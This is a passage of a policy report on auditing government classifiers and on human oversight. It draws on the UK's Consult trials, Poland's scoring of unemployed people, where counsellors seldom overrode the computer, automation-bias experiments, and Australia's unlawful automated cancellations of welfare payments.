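Not all of these were the AI's mistakes. Some reviewers used "Other" for negative remarks, or when they had overlooked a theme on the list. When the officials looked again, they often found that the missing theme had been on the AI's original long list, and they thought they should have changed the AI's themes less.

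In the benefits test, the AI could not choose "None of the above". Reviewers chose it for 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200. The Incubator for AI takes this low figure as a sign that the list of themes had no major gaps, which is reasonable for common themes. But its comparison of theme rankings leaves out every theme with less than 5% of the responses to a question. If 200 out of 5,000 people (4%) raised the same problem and the AI missed half of them, the comparison would not change.

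The transport tool searches separately for rare themes that may matter for policy, which its developers call "golden insights". In live pilots, the tool found 90% of the golden insights on the final list. But officials made that list by editing the tool's suggestions after reading a random sample of responses. If the tool missed a view held by five people and none of them was in the sample, the view would not be on the list or count as a miss. In the blind test, which covered only main themes, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes (75%) that people had identified.

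For an office that tracks directives, a rare category, such as truly urgent orders, may matter most.

### Whether the errors change decisions

The evaluators used theme rankings to estimate whether the AI's errors would mislead policymakers. In Scotland, the AI's ranking of a theme differed from the reviewers' by about one place on average. Makinson and colleagues report that the top three themes on the second question were unchanged, but their order differed. The AI put theme A first, with 318 responses to 277 for theme B, while the reviewers put B first, with 329 to 250 for A. A minister asking for the public's main concern would have received a different answer. On four of the other five questions, one theme's rank differed by four or five places.

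None of the tests measured whether using the AI changed officials' recommendations. The UK government credits Consult with helping to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but that doesn't show that the decision was better. A ministry could test the AI's effect on advice by giving two teams the same responses, but only one team the AI's analysis, and comparing their recommendations. UK government guidance recommends evaluating AI tools regularly after full roll-out and planning evaluations that still work when the tool changes.

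### Errors in each category

A classifier can have a good average score and still perform badly on one category. The Scottish figures for the second question include how often reviewers added and removed each theme, so anyone can calculate precision and recall for each one.

| Theme | Times the AI used it | Times reviewers used it | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 318 | 250 | 74% | 94% |
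| B | 277 | 329 | 94% | 79% |
| C | 109 | 142 | 98% | 75% |
| J | 6 | 10 | 83% | 50% |
| All ten themes | 960 | 1,028 | 85% | 79% |

The AI assigned theme A to too many responses and theme B to too few, so the two themes changed places. Rewriting their descriptions could probably improve both results. The AI found only half of the ten responses on theme J, the rarest theme, but ten responses are too few for a reliable estimate.

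Auditors of a directive classifier should publish a table like this for each label and break the errors down by ministry, because errors may depend on who wrote the text. The Department for Transport cites research by Ashwin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' mistakes in labelling interviews were related to who was being interviewed. The British tests found no meaningful difference in accuracy between disabled and non-disabled respondents, and no consistent differences between other groups. But a classifier might still mislabel directives more often when a ministry writes in an unusual style.

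These calculations treat the reviewers as correct. For a proper reference set, at least two people who know the subject should label each directive without seeing the AI's answer or each other's. A third person can settle disagreements, but the auditor should keep the original labels. If two experienced officials often disagree about whether an order is urgent, the office should define "urgent" more clearly before trying to improve the model.

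### Repeated runs and changed wording

Language models can be more consistent than people. According to the Department for Transport, Gilardi and colleagues (2023) found that two runs of ChatGPT, on a setting that reduced randomness, gave the same label 97% of the time, while two trained annotators agreed 79% of the time. But a model can make the same mistake on every run, so an auditor has to measure accuracy separately from consistency.

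Accuracy also depends on how hard the task is. In research by Kirsten and colleagues (2024), also cited by the department, GPT-4's agreement with people, corrected for chance, fell from 0.97 on simpler tasks to 0.56 on more complex ones. Newer models may do better, but a high score for copying out a ministry's name would not show that a model can judge whether the ministry has completed its task.

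The transport team averaged its blind theme-generation results over five runs. It also had the tool label each response several times and keep only the themes that most runs chose, which improved the results. Small changes to the prompt affected the output, and the team had to rewrite and retest its prompts whenever it changed models.

An auditor could run a directive classifier on the reference set repeatedly, before and after each model update, and could also test how it responds to changes in wording. The labels should stay the same if "as soon as possible" becomes "at the earliest opportunity", but the deadline should change if the phrase becomes "by Friday". When the model changes, the office should compare the results label by label, because two models with the same average score can make different mistakes.

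### Confidence and stated reasons

A model that flagged its own doubtful labels would save reviewers time. The transport team tested this using the probability the model assigned to each answer as it produced it. The probability was close to 100% every time, even when reviewers thought the answer was wrong, so an office that checked only low-confidence labels would have had almost nothing to check.

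Consult writes a reason for each label, and users of the transport tool liked similar explanations. A reason that quotes the text is easy to check, but it may not describe what produced the label. DSIT lists the risk that the model's decision-making is opaque and hard to explain.

An auditor can test the reasons a model gives for its labels by changing the text of a directive. Suppose the model marks the export refund order urgent and gives the phrase "as soon as possible" as its reason. If the auditor deletes the phrase and the model still marks the order urgent, something else in the text may have been enough for that label. If the label changes when the auditor keeps the phrase but replaces "finance" with "sports", the stated reason left out something important. One such result proves little, since the rest of the order may also support the label, but a pattern over a few hundred directives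 would show whether officials can rely on the reasons.

### What the logs should hold

To reconstruct how a label was produced, an auditor needs the text exactly as the model received it, the full prompt, the model's version and settings, and the output. The log should also record who reviewed the label, when, and what they changed. The exact text matters because the model may not have received the whole document. The American contract tool, for example, gave its model only the opening pages.

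Consult's application kept the AI's themes beside the reviewer's and recorded when each reviewer opened a response, so the evaluators could count changes and time the checks. The code is also public. But DSIT lists the "model version" as "2024-02-01 - API Version", which identifies the interface that software uses to reach the model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the entry cannot identify a release of that model. An outsider trying to repeat the tests would not know which release to use.

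### How many labels to check

Suppose an office expects about 5% of its labels to be wrong and wants to estimate the true rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the sample size is

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456.2

so the office needs 457 labels, drawn at random. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that gives 95% confidence. If two people spend five minutes on each label, the work takes about 76 hours. An office with only 1,000 labels in total needs about 314, because the sample would then cover much of the whole.

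The sample size needed depends on the expected error rate. In the benefits test, reviewers changed something in 27% of responses. At that rate, the same margin of 2 percentage points would require a sample of about 1,900 responses.

A random sample also contains few examples of anything rare. If 2% of directives are urgent, a sample of 457 would contain only about nine urgent ones. A model that misses a quarter of all urgent directives would still identify all nine about 7.5% of the time, and the office might conclude that it never misses any. To estimate a recall of around 90% to within 5 points, reviewers would need about 139 urgent directives, and finding that many by random sampling would mean reading nearly 7,000.

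The office can do better by sampling some groups more heavily. For example, a model might mark 300 of 10,000 directives as urgent. Auditors check all 300 and find that 160 are urgent, so precision is 53%. From the other 9,700, they pick out 700 that mention emergencies or near deadlines, check half of them, and find 15 urgent ones, which suggests 30 in that group. They check 450 of the remaining 9,000 at random and find one, which suggests 20 in that group. The model therefore caught 160 of an estimated 210 urgent directives, a recall of about 76%.

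The auditors have read 1,100 directives and found 176 urgent ones, while a purely random sample of that size would have contained about 23. But the recall estimate depends heavily on a single directive, and would have been 84% if the auditors had not happened to draw the one urgent directive among the 450. They should publish the range of plausible values and, if it is too wide to be useful, check more of the 9,000.

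### Public records of AI tools

The British government uses a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to tell the public about such tools. A record covers why a tool is used, which officials are responsible, and how the model works. Consult's record is much more informative than anything Pakistan has published about PMOS. It names the model, describes each step, and includes the test in which the AI did worse than the two advisers.

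However, the records can appear after a tool is already in use. DSIT published Consult's record on 14 May 2025, after officials had used the tool on the Scottish consultation, and described it as "pre-deployment" with a limited number of test users. That description is defensible, since the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* still describes tests on a small number of live consultations and a wider roll-out planned for 2027. But those tests have informed real policy. The Department for Transport had already used its own tool to analyse 200,000 responses when it reported that it had drafted a record and would publish it later.

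Two tools are too few to judge how well departments comply overall. Calculating a compliance rate would require both a count of the published records and a list of the tools that should have them.

In Consult's record, DSIT states that there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions, and it leaves complaints about consultation responses to each department. Users of the tool can edit any label they disagree with, but the people who wrote the responses cannot.

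## Poland: officials who could override the computer and seldom did

Polish job counsellors could override a computer's classification of unemployed people, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Reviewers in the British test on disability benefits had a similar power, and changed the AI's labels on 27% of responses. The Polish tool, used from 2014 to 2019, contained no AI and simply added up scores from a questionnaire. It is still relevant to any office that expects officials to correct a model, because the scoring rules, the override rate and some of the counsellors' reasons became public.

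### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

Poland has job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. Before 2014, their staff gave priority to groups named in the law, such as single parents and the long-term unemployed. Critics said this left staff too much discretion and that staff favoured more skilled people. The labour ministry replaced the groups with a computer profile of each person, which it presented as more objective.

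In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstruct the scoring. Software filled in eight of the 24 answers from the job centre's records, including age, sex, education and time out of work. A counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and picked answers from a list the unemployed person could not see. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant the person was harder to employ.

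The total determined which of three profiles a person received, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. The shares below come from *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas.

| Profile | Points | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0–22 | 2–5% | Mainly job placement, with training or a business subsidy in justified cases |
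| Second | 23–59 | About two thirds | The widest range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| Third | 60–155 | About 30% | Outsourced services and special programmes, if the job centre had any |

*E-government in the welfare state* (2016), by the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reports that 38% of job centres offered no programme for the third profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that 300,000 to 400,000 people a year may have had trouble getting help for this reason. The one advantage of the third profile was free health insurance without any duty to look for work.

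A woman over 50 with little schooling and a serious disability, living in a remote village and out of work for two years, got 30 points for those facts, half of what would put her in the third profile. The rest depended on the interview. Saying that the job centre should find her work added 7 points, and saying that she had registered mainly for health insurance added 4. One of the 30 points was for being a woman, so the same answers that left a man in the second profile with 59 points would put a woman in the third.

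### Why counsellors left the result alone

The ministry let counsellors change a profile if they disagreed with it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports early ministry figures showing that 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, but that they changed only 0.58% of profiles. Many counsellors evidently knew how to override the computer but hardly ever did. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, so if the counsellor profiled each of them once, 0.58% comes to about 1.4 changes per counsellor.

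Overriding the computer took more work than accepting its result. The counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that the system registered every change. The ministry could then inspect the changes. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider each result in detail, but they also feared trouble if a supervisor later questioned a change. Accepting a bad profile carried no such risk, since the computer had produced it.

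The interviews took 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less, or about 15 seconds per question. One understaffed office processed 60–70 people a day at roughly seven minutes each, which fills a working day and leaves no time to write justifications.

The ministry's manual also described the purpose of overrides narrowly. It allowed counsellors to make a change when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. This treats an override largely as a safeguard against misleading answers, and a counsellor who had read the manual might not think to challenge the scoring itself.

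But counsellors could influence the result without overriding it. The 22 possible answers to a question about obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was having no address. Others looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found that some counsellors made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile regardless of the score.

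The override rate doesn't count judgements officials make while filling in the form. Similarly, a clerk using an AI classifier could reword the summary of a directive until the model assigns the label the clerk wants, and the log would show that the clerk accepted the model's answer.

Practice also varied between offices. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer's decision as final, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. A later study of the Polish tool, *How Context Matters*, concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the mental limitations of the individual user.

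### Six overrides and fifty errors

A low override rate alone does not show whether the computer was nearly always right or officials accepted its mistakes.

Suppose an AI model labels 1,000 directives and gets 50 wrong, and officials override six labels, which is close to the Polish rate. If all six overrides are right, they correct 12% of the errors and leave 44, so the error rate falls only from 5% to 4.4%. If two of the six change labels that were correct, officials have fixed four errors and added two, which leaves 48. But if the model made only six errors, six overrides could have fixed them all.

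High override rates are ambiguous too. The British reviewers may have changed more labels because the AI made more mistakes, because a single response could have several labels, or because they only had to change a tick and save.

To resolve this, the office has to check accepted labels as well as overrides against a reference set like the one described earlier. It can then estimate what share of wrong labels officials changed and what share of their changes were right.

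The office can also plant errors to estimate how many real ones officials miss. Suppose it adds 40 deliberately wrong labels to the queue and officials change 10 of them, or 25%. If officials catch real errors at the same rate, and their six other overrides were all correct, the model made about 24 real errors and 18 are still in the records. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, which is likely if someone invents them in a hurry.

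Accuracy probably does not explain why Poland's counsellors accepted the profiles. AlgorithmWatch reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted changes. Some of this dissatisfaction may have been with the limits on help rather than with the scores. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021), which analyses how officials built the tool, provides stronger evidence. It found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a statistical model from psychology and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses.

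The designers adjusted the points to raise a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions correlate. A high value suggests that the questions measure the same thing, but it does not show that this thing is employability, or that people with high scores took longer to find work. Still, the number of wrong profiles is unknown, because no one had established a correct profile for each person to compare them with.

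### How the scheme ended

The pressure that ended profiling came mostly from outside the job centres. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret, but the online journal Dziennik Internautów published leaked staff instructions in 2014, and the Panoptykon Foundation sued to obtain the algorithm and won in 2016. According to Panoptykon, unemployed people could ask for a new profile if their circumstances had changed, but not because they thought the counsellor or the computer had made a mistake.

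Poland's Supreme Audit Office called it "discriminating" to exclude people in the third profile from most help. AlgorithmWatch adds that the auditors found the system ineffective, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in that profile. Overrides could have done little to fix this, because a counsellor could move one woman back into the second profile but could not remove the extra point that the software gave to every woman.

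Poland's Ombudsman took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018. According to the summary in the Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), it struck down the provision that let a minister regulate the profiling, with effect after 12 months. The Ombudsman had objected that parliament should have set out in law what data the tool could use. The Tribunal rejected the Ombudsman's other objection, holding that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. According to another Tribunal document, the Tribunal later notified parliament and the minister of gaps in the law on how job centres set profiles.

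The ruling therefore did not depend on how often the profiles were wrong or whether counsellors could realistically correct them. A government could meet the Tribunal's objection by writing the same flawed questionnaire into a statute. Poland's government instead gave up profiling. *Faster help from the employment office* (gov.pl, 2019) reports that in May 2019 the president signed a law ending the duty to assign profiles.

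### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Poland's figures are consistent with it, but counsellors may also accept results they know are wrong because they fear a supervisor. Experiments can remove the pressure from supervisors and from people waiting to be seen.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report finding no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts, using a prediction about the teachers and other evidence that cast doubt on it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had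 the same result, but participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a group stereotype.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not favour the algorithm either, and they did not follow stereotypes. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert, so the result might not hold in a calmer period or another country.

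These experiments are good evidence that people do not trust an algorithm more than an expert, but weaker evidence that people check an algorithm's advice properly. Someone who accepts nine out of ten bad recommendations, whether they come from an algorithm or a colleague, would show no automation bias by this measure but would still be a poor safeguard.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its scientific service, tested the safeguard more directly in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 banking and human resources professionals from Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead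 of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

Even an attentive reviewer may struggle to notice this kind of fault, because a recommendation to reject one woman can look reasonable and the bias shows up only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations. The same would be true of a model that regularly gave one ministry shorter deadlines than the others.

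Unlike a score, a language model also supplies fluent reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors received six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. These doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others, although all of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. No group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. The sample was also small, and the participants were doctors rather than civil servants.

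Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often noticed when the computer was wrong. They use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault gave some cases the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute links the good results to the staff's freedom to use other information, and adds that this works better when people have experience of making the decisions without the tool.

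This counts against the idea that officials inevitably defer to a computer, although it was not a randomised experiment. Hotline staff had information that the score did not capture, and they had done the job before the score was introduced. A Polish counsellor with four minutes and a fixed list of answers had much less information to judge by. An official who sees only a model's summary of a directive would be in a similar position.

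### Whether a requirement to review makes things worse

Many governments now rely on human oversight as a safeguard, and some require it by law. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and argues that this is a mistake, because the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can also blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

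Poland fits much of this pattern. The ministry could describe profiling as a tool that left the final decision to counsellors, although the workload and the warning on the screen discouraged them from making that decision themselves. The data protection authority and civil society groups did not think the override option made the system safe, and they criticised the system from before it started until it ended.

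Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case through a democratic process before the agency could use the tool. Poland would have failed early on, because the ministry left the scoring rules out of the law and parliament did not discuss them. But the proposal would be hard to apply to minor tools, because few legislatures would want to debate a model that only suggests topic headings for directives.

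The main reply to Green is that his first step is too pessimistic. People often review badly because they have not been given the means to do it well. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists several mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including that reviewers have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system. Polish counsellors formally had both. They were better placed than officials whose software cannot be overridden, but this did not help the unemployed very much.

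Better design might change this. Reviewers could form their own judgement before seeing the machine's, which would reduce the anchoring that probably inflated some of the British scores. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an online test of this idea, in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose first and could then revise their answer, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. People still sometimes followed wrong advice, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

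| Remedy | In a directive tracker | Evidence from these studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More time | Cap the number of labels that one official reviews in a day | A forced wait was one of the designs in the online experiment. Poland's figures show a shortage of time, but not the effect of adding more |
| Authority to override | Protect officials who change a label for a good reason | Not tested separately. Hotline staff overrode wrong scores even when a supervisor had to approve |
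| Access to the source text | Show the whole directive beside the label | Not tested separately. Hotline staff could use information beyond the score |
| First judgement without the AI | Hide the model's label until the official has entered one | Tested with online participants, not with officials |
| Planted errors | Mix some labels known to be wrong into the queue | The Pakistani trial used them to measure reliance on AI, but did not test whether they make reviewers more careful |

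Airport security staff already work with planted errors. Their X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag. An office that plants wrong labels on directives must remove each one before it triggers a reminder or closes a file. Officials also need to know about the practice, or they may reasonably feel that someone is setting traps for them.

An auditor needs to know why an official changed a label, but in Poland the duty to explain changes helped discourage counsellors from making them. The office could ask for one sentence whether an official accepts or rejects a label, so that both take the same effort. An official who accepts a 30-day deadline for the refund order would then have to write where the 30 days came from.

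Having officials judge every directive before they see the model's label would use up much of the time the model was meant to save. At five minutes each, 1,000 directives take about 83 hours. The office could instead hide the model's labels for a random tenth of the directives, which officials could judge in about eight hours. Those 100 judgements would give a rough estimate of how often officials disagree with the model when they have not seen its label. If they disagree on 15% of these directives but override only 0.6% of labels on the rest, the low override rate is mostly due to deference.

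## Australia: compliance software that left out a legal discretion

Between April 2022 and July 2024, Australian welfare software unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 unemployed people. Parliament had changed the law so that an official had to consider whether cancelling a payment was the right response, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. The software used fixed rules rather than AI, but this is a clear case of entrenchment, in which a judgement built into a system becomes routine and hard to notice, contest or change.

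The software runs the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), which monitors whether unemployed people do what the government requires in return for their benefits. Much like a directive tracker, it applies a fixed rule when someone records a missed task. The consequences are more serious than the reminder a late ministry gets, because people who miss appointments can lose the money they need for food and rent.

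### Robodebt, the precedent

Australia had already had a scandal over automated welfare decisions. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme now known as Robodebt, the government tried to recover money from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The benefit depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. If someone did not supply payslips, the scheme spread the yearly total evenly across the fortnights.

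Suppose a shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. Her income for the year is $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. Under a simplified rule that takes 50 cents off the benefit for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, averaging would make it appear that she was overpaid $425 in each of those 13 fortnights. The government would demand $5,525 that she does not owe.

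The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that officials had disregarded legal advice. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging was not consistent with the law. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view, but the department left the firm's advice in draft. The Commission also called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm.

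### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The TCF began in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets its rules, and the agency Services Australia pays the benefits and applies the penalties. Outside firms, known as providers, help most job seekers find work and police their compliance.

If someone misses an appointment or applies for too few jobs, the provider decides whether they had a valid reason and, if not, records a demerit. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that they can meet the requirements. After five in six months, Services Australia checks again. Anyone it considers capable enters the "Penalty Zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they have to wait four weeks and reapply.

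Before each penalty, an official at Services Australia investigated whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded no reasonable excuse for a third failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately. This matched the original law, under which the official "must" apply the penalty.

An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may". According to the government's explanatory memorandum, officials could now choose not to impose a penalty if it would have no practical effect or was not "the appropriate response to the person's failure". Its example was a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

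| Question | Law before April 2022 | Law from April 2022 | What happened throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the person have a reasonable excuse? | An official decides | An official decides | An official decided and recorded the answer |
| If not, should the payment stop? | Yes, always | An official decides | The software stopped it |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two reports by the office that investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the officials did not consider the second question either. Neither their procedures nor the software had changed.

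The count of 964 people covers only cancellations. The new discretion also applied to the smaller penalties of one or two weeks' payment, which DEWR did not pause until March 2025.

### How the old rule survived

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had meant the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it saw no need to change anything. The explanatory memorandum showed the same intention, but the amendment Parliament passed contained a broad discretion.

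DEWR's policy team and its lawyers could both have noticed the conflict, but the policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording would do. The lawyers did not consider how the wording would affect automated cancellations.

Services Australia came closer to catching the problem. After reading a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean and called it "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill would support existing processes, and said it understood that Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. Services Australia raised no further concerns. Removing "must" was a small part of a large bill that the government was preparing in a hurry.

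Later testing was unlikely to reveal the fault because DEWR checked new versions of the software against its business rules, the department's own description of what the software should do, rather than against the law. If those rules require a cancellation, software that cancels will pass. Services Australia's quality checks did look for decisions without a basis in law, but its staff assumed that the automatic cancellations had one.

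A single test case from the memorandum could have exposed the fault. A tester could have entered a person who missed a morning appointment without an excuse but came in that afternoon, then checked whether the official could choose not to penalise them.

DEWR later hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system. According to Austaxpolicy, a policy website, the review considered whether the coded rules could be traced to the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that Deloitte found that the software's logic did not match the intent of the legislation, and that Deloitte could not vouch for the decisions the software produced.

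Deloitte had to reissue its *Statement of Assurance* (2025) with corrected citations, though the firm said this did not affect the findings. In October 2025, it apologised to DEWR for the quality of its final report and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. Deloitte's main conclusion is still credible, because the Ombudsman separately reached a similar one and DEWR accepts that it did not translate the law properly into the software.

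### What job seekers could see

A person whose payment stopped got a phone call and a letter. The letter template said that the person had no reasonable excuse but gave no detailed reasons, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Information about how to seek a review was in small print at the end.

People could seek a review of a cancellation and eventually take it to a tribunal. But to object on the correct ground, a job seeker had to know that the law had changed and that the official had skipped a step. DEWR's own lawyers had not connected the two. People also could not appeal against the demerits that had brought them to the Penalty Zone.

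First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but, on average, 16% of people using the employment service. The software cancelled every payment that reached the automatic step, so the gap must have arisen earlier, for example in who received demerits or whose excuses officials accepted. An official with discretion at that last step might have narrowed the gap or widened it.

### Ten months from warning to pause

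Outside lawyers first raised the fault in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning, and received the final advice in September.

Some people lost their payment more than once, so there were 985 unlawful cancellations in all. If these occurred at the average rate of about 37 a month, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' warning.

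The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but thought the draft advice gave it enough reason to act. This seems right, because an unnecessary pause would only have delayed some penalties, while continuing risked unlawfully taking four weeks' income from people already below the poverty line. DEWR did at least act on draft advice, unlike the department that faced the same question over Robodebt.

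Changing the software was risky. Two earlier errors had kept 1,165 job seekers in the Penalty Zone for too long, and the repairs caused a third error, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. Deloitte found that the system had become increasingly unstable.

But DEWR paused the cancellations manually, so the difficulty of changing code does not explain the ten months. It explains more of what happened afterwards, when DEWR had to build a lawful version of the process.

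Australian law treats decisions made by these programs as decisions of DEWR's secretary, the official who heads the department. This avoids the problem of many hands, because one person answers for every cancellation, but it did not ensure prompt disclosure outside the department. DEWR did not publicly announce that it had paused the cancellations, and it first briefed the Ombudsman in late November 2024. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters threatening people with cancellations that DEWR had already paused.

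### Repairs up to 2026

DEWR first offered compensation only to people who, in its view, would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964, at about $1,440 each, or roughly four weeks' benefit. If DEWR applied that test accurately, lawful use of the discretion would have let about two in three people keep their payment. This suggests that the discretion mattered, but the estimate is uncertain because DEWR was reconstructing decisions up to three years old and may have given people the benefit of the doubt.

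The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this process unfair, partly because people who disagreed had to find old evidence to correct the agencies' mistake. According to DEWR, anyone affected by an incorrect cancellation can now apply, including for non-financial losses, and the department began sending invitations in batches in October 2026.

The 2022 law also required the secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards covering matters such as bias, privacy and transparency. DEWR worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023, then set it aside after the Royal Commission's report to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have adopted the safeguards and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October, four and a half years after Parliament required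 the framework.

In August 2026 DEWR's secretary announced a staged return to normal operation. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan expected the penalties covered by the 2022 discretion to resume in early 2027. The government has promised to involve humans in key decisions and to use discretion properly where the law requires it.

Two other powers resumed on 26 October 2026. One lets the government cancel a suspended payment if the recipient does not "reconnect" with employment services within four weeks. In September 2024 DEWR found that the software counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two fewer days to reconnect.

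Far more people may have lost payments through the reconnection rule. The news site The Point (2026) reports an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a legal advocacy group, that about 310,000 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024. The Ombudsman has acknowledged concerns about these cancellations but did not investigate them, so the estimate remains the group's claim.

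The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says that in one year before the pause, the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the rules that are returning. The centre and other groups on DEWR's advisory panel objected that the department had not answered their questions about lawful decision-making.

### The case for consistent software

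A defender of automation could argue that the human parts of the TCF were worse. Software applies one rule to everyone, and its records make it possible to count mistakes. DEWR could identify all 985 cancellations, but it could not tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions people had challenged or how their complaints about providers had ended.

Services Australia also found problems with many of the providers' decisions. It rejected 27% of the 18,170 failures it investigated in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024. In three months of 2024, it assessed 3,820 people and found that 51% could not meet the requirements their providers had set.

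These figures partly reflect what the providers knew. In 60% of the cases where Services Australia found someone incapable, the main reason was information that the person had only just disclosed. A program using the provider's records would have lacked that information too.

Services Australia rejected the failures recorded against many people in the Penalty Zone after talking to them, most often because of a medical condition or because the person had confused one requirement with another. Software that treated every recorded failure as final would have been consistent, but it would have allowed roughly 4,900 penalties that these conversations prevented.

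Treating people alike is fair only if their cases are alike in the ways that matter. Parliament created the discretion because someone who arrives a few hours late differs from someone who never comes. Because the law required officials to consider that difference, a rule that ignored it was unlawful even when applied consistently.

The argument about traces is stronger, but it applies mostly after someone has found the fault. For 17 months the software did exactly what DEWR expected, so nothing in its records revealed that a judgement was missing. Once the lawyers had spotted the problem, the same records made it possible to find the people affected and pay them. If officials had each made the mistake in their own way, DEWR might never have known how many people it had harmed.

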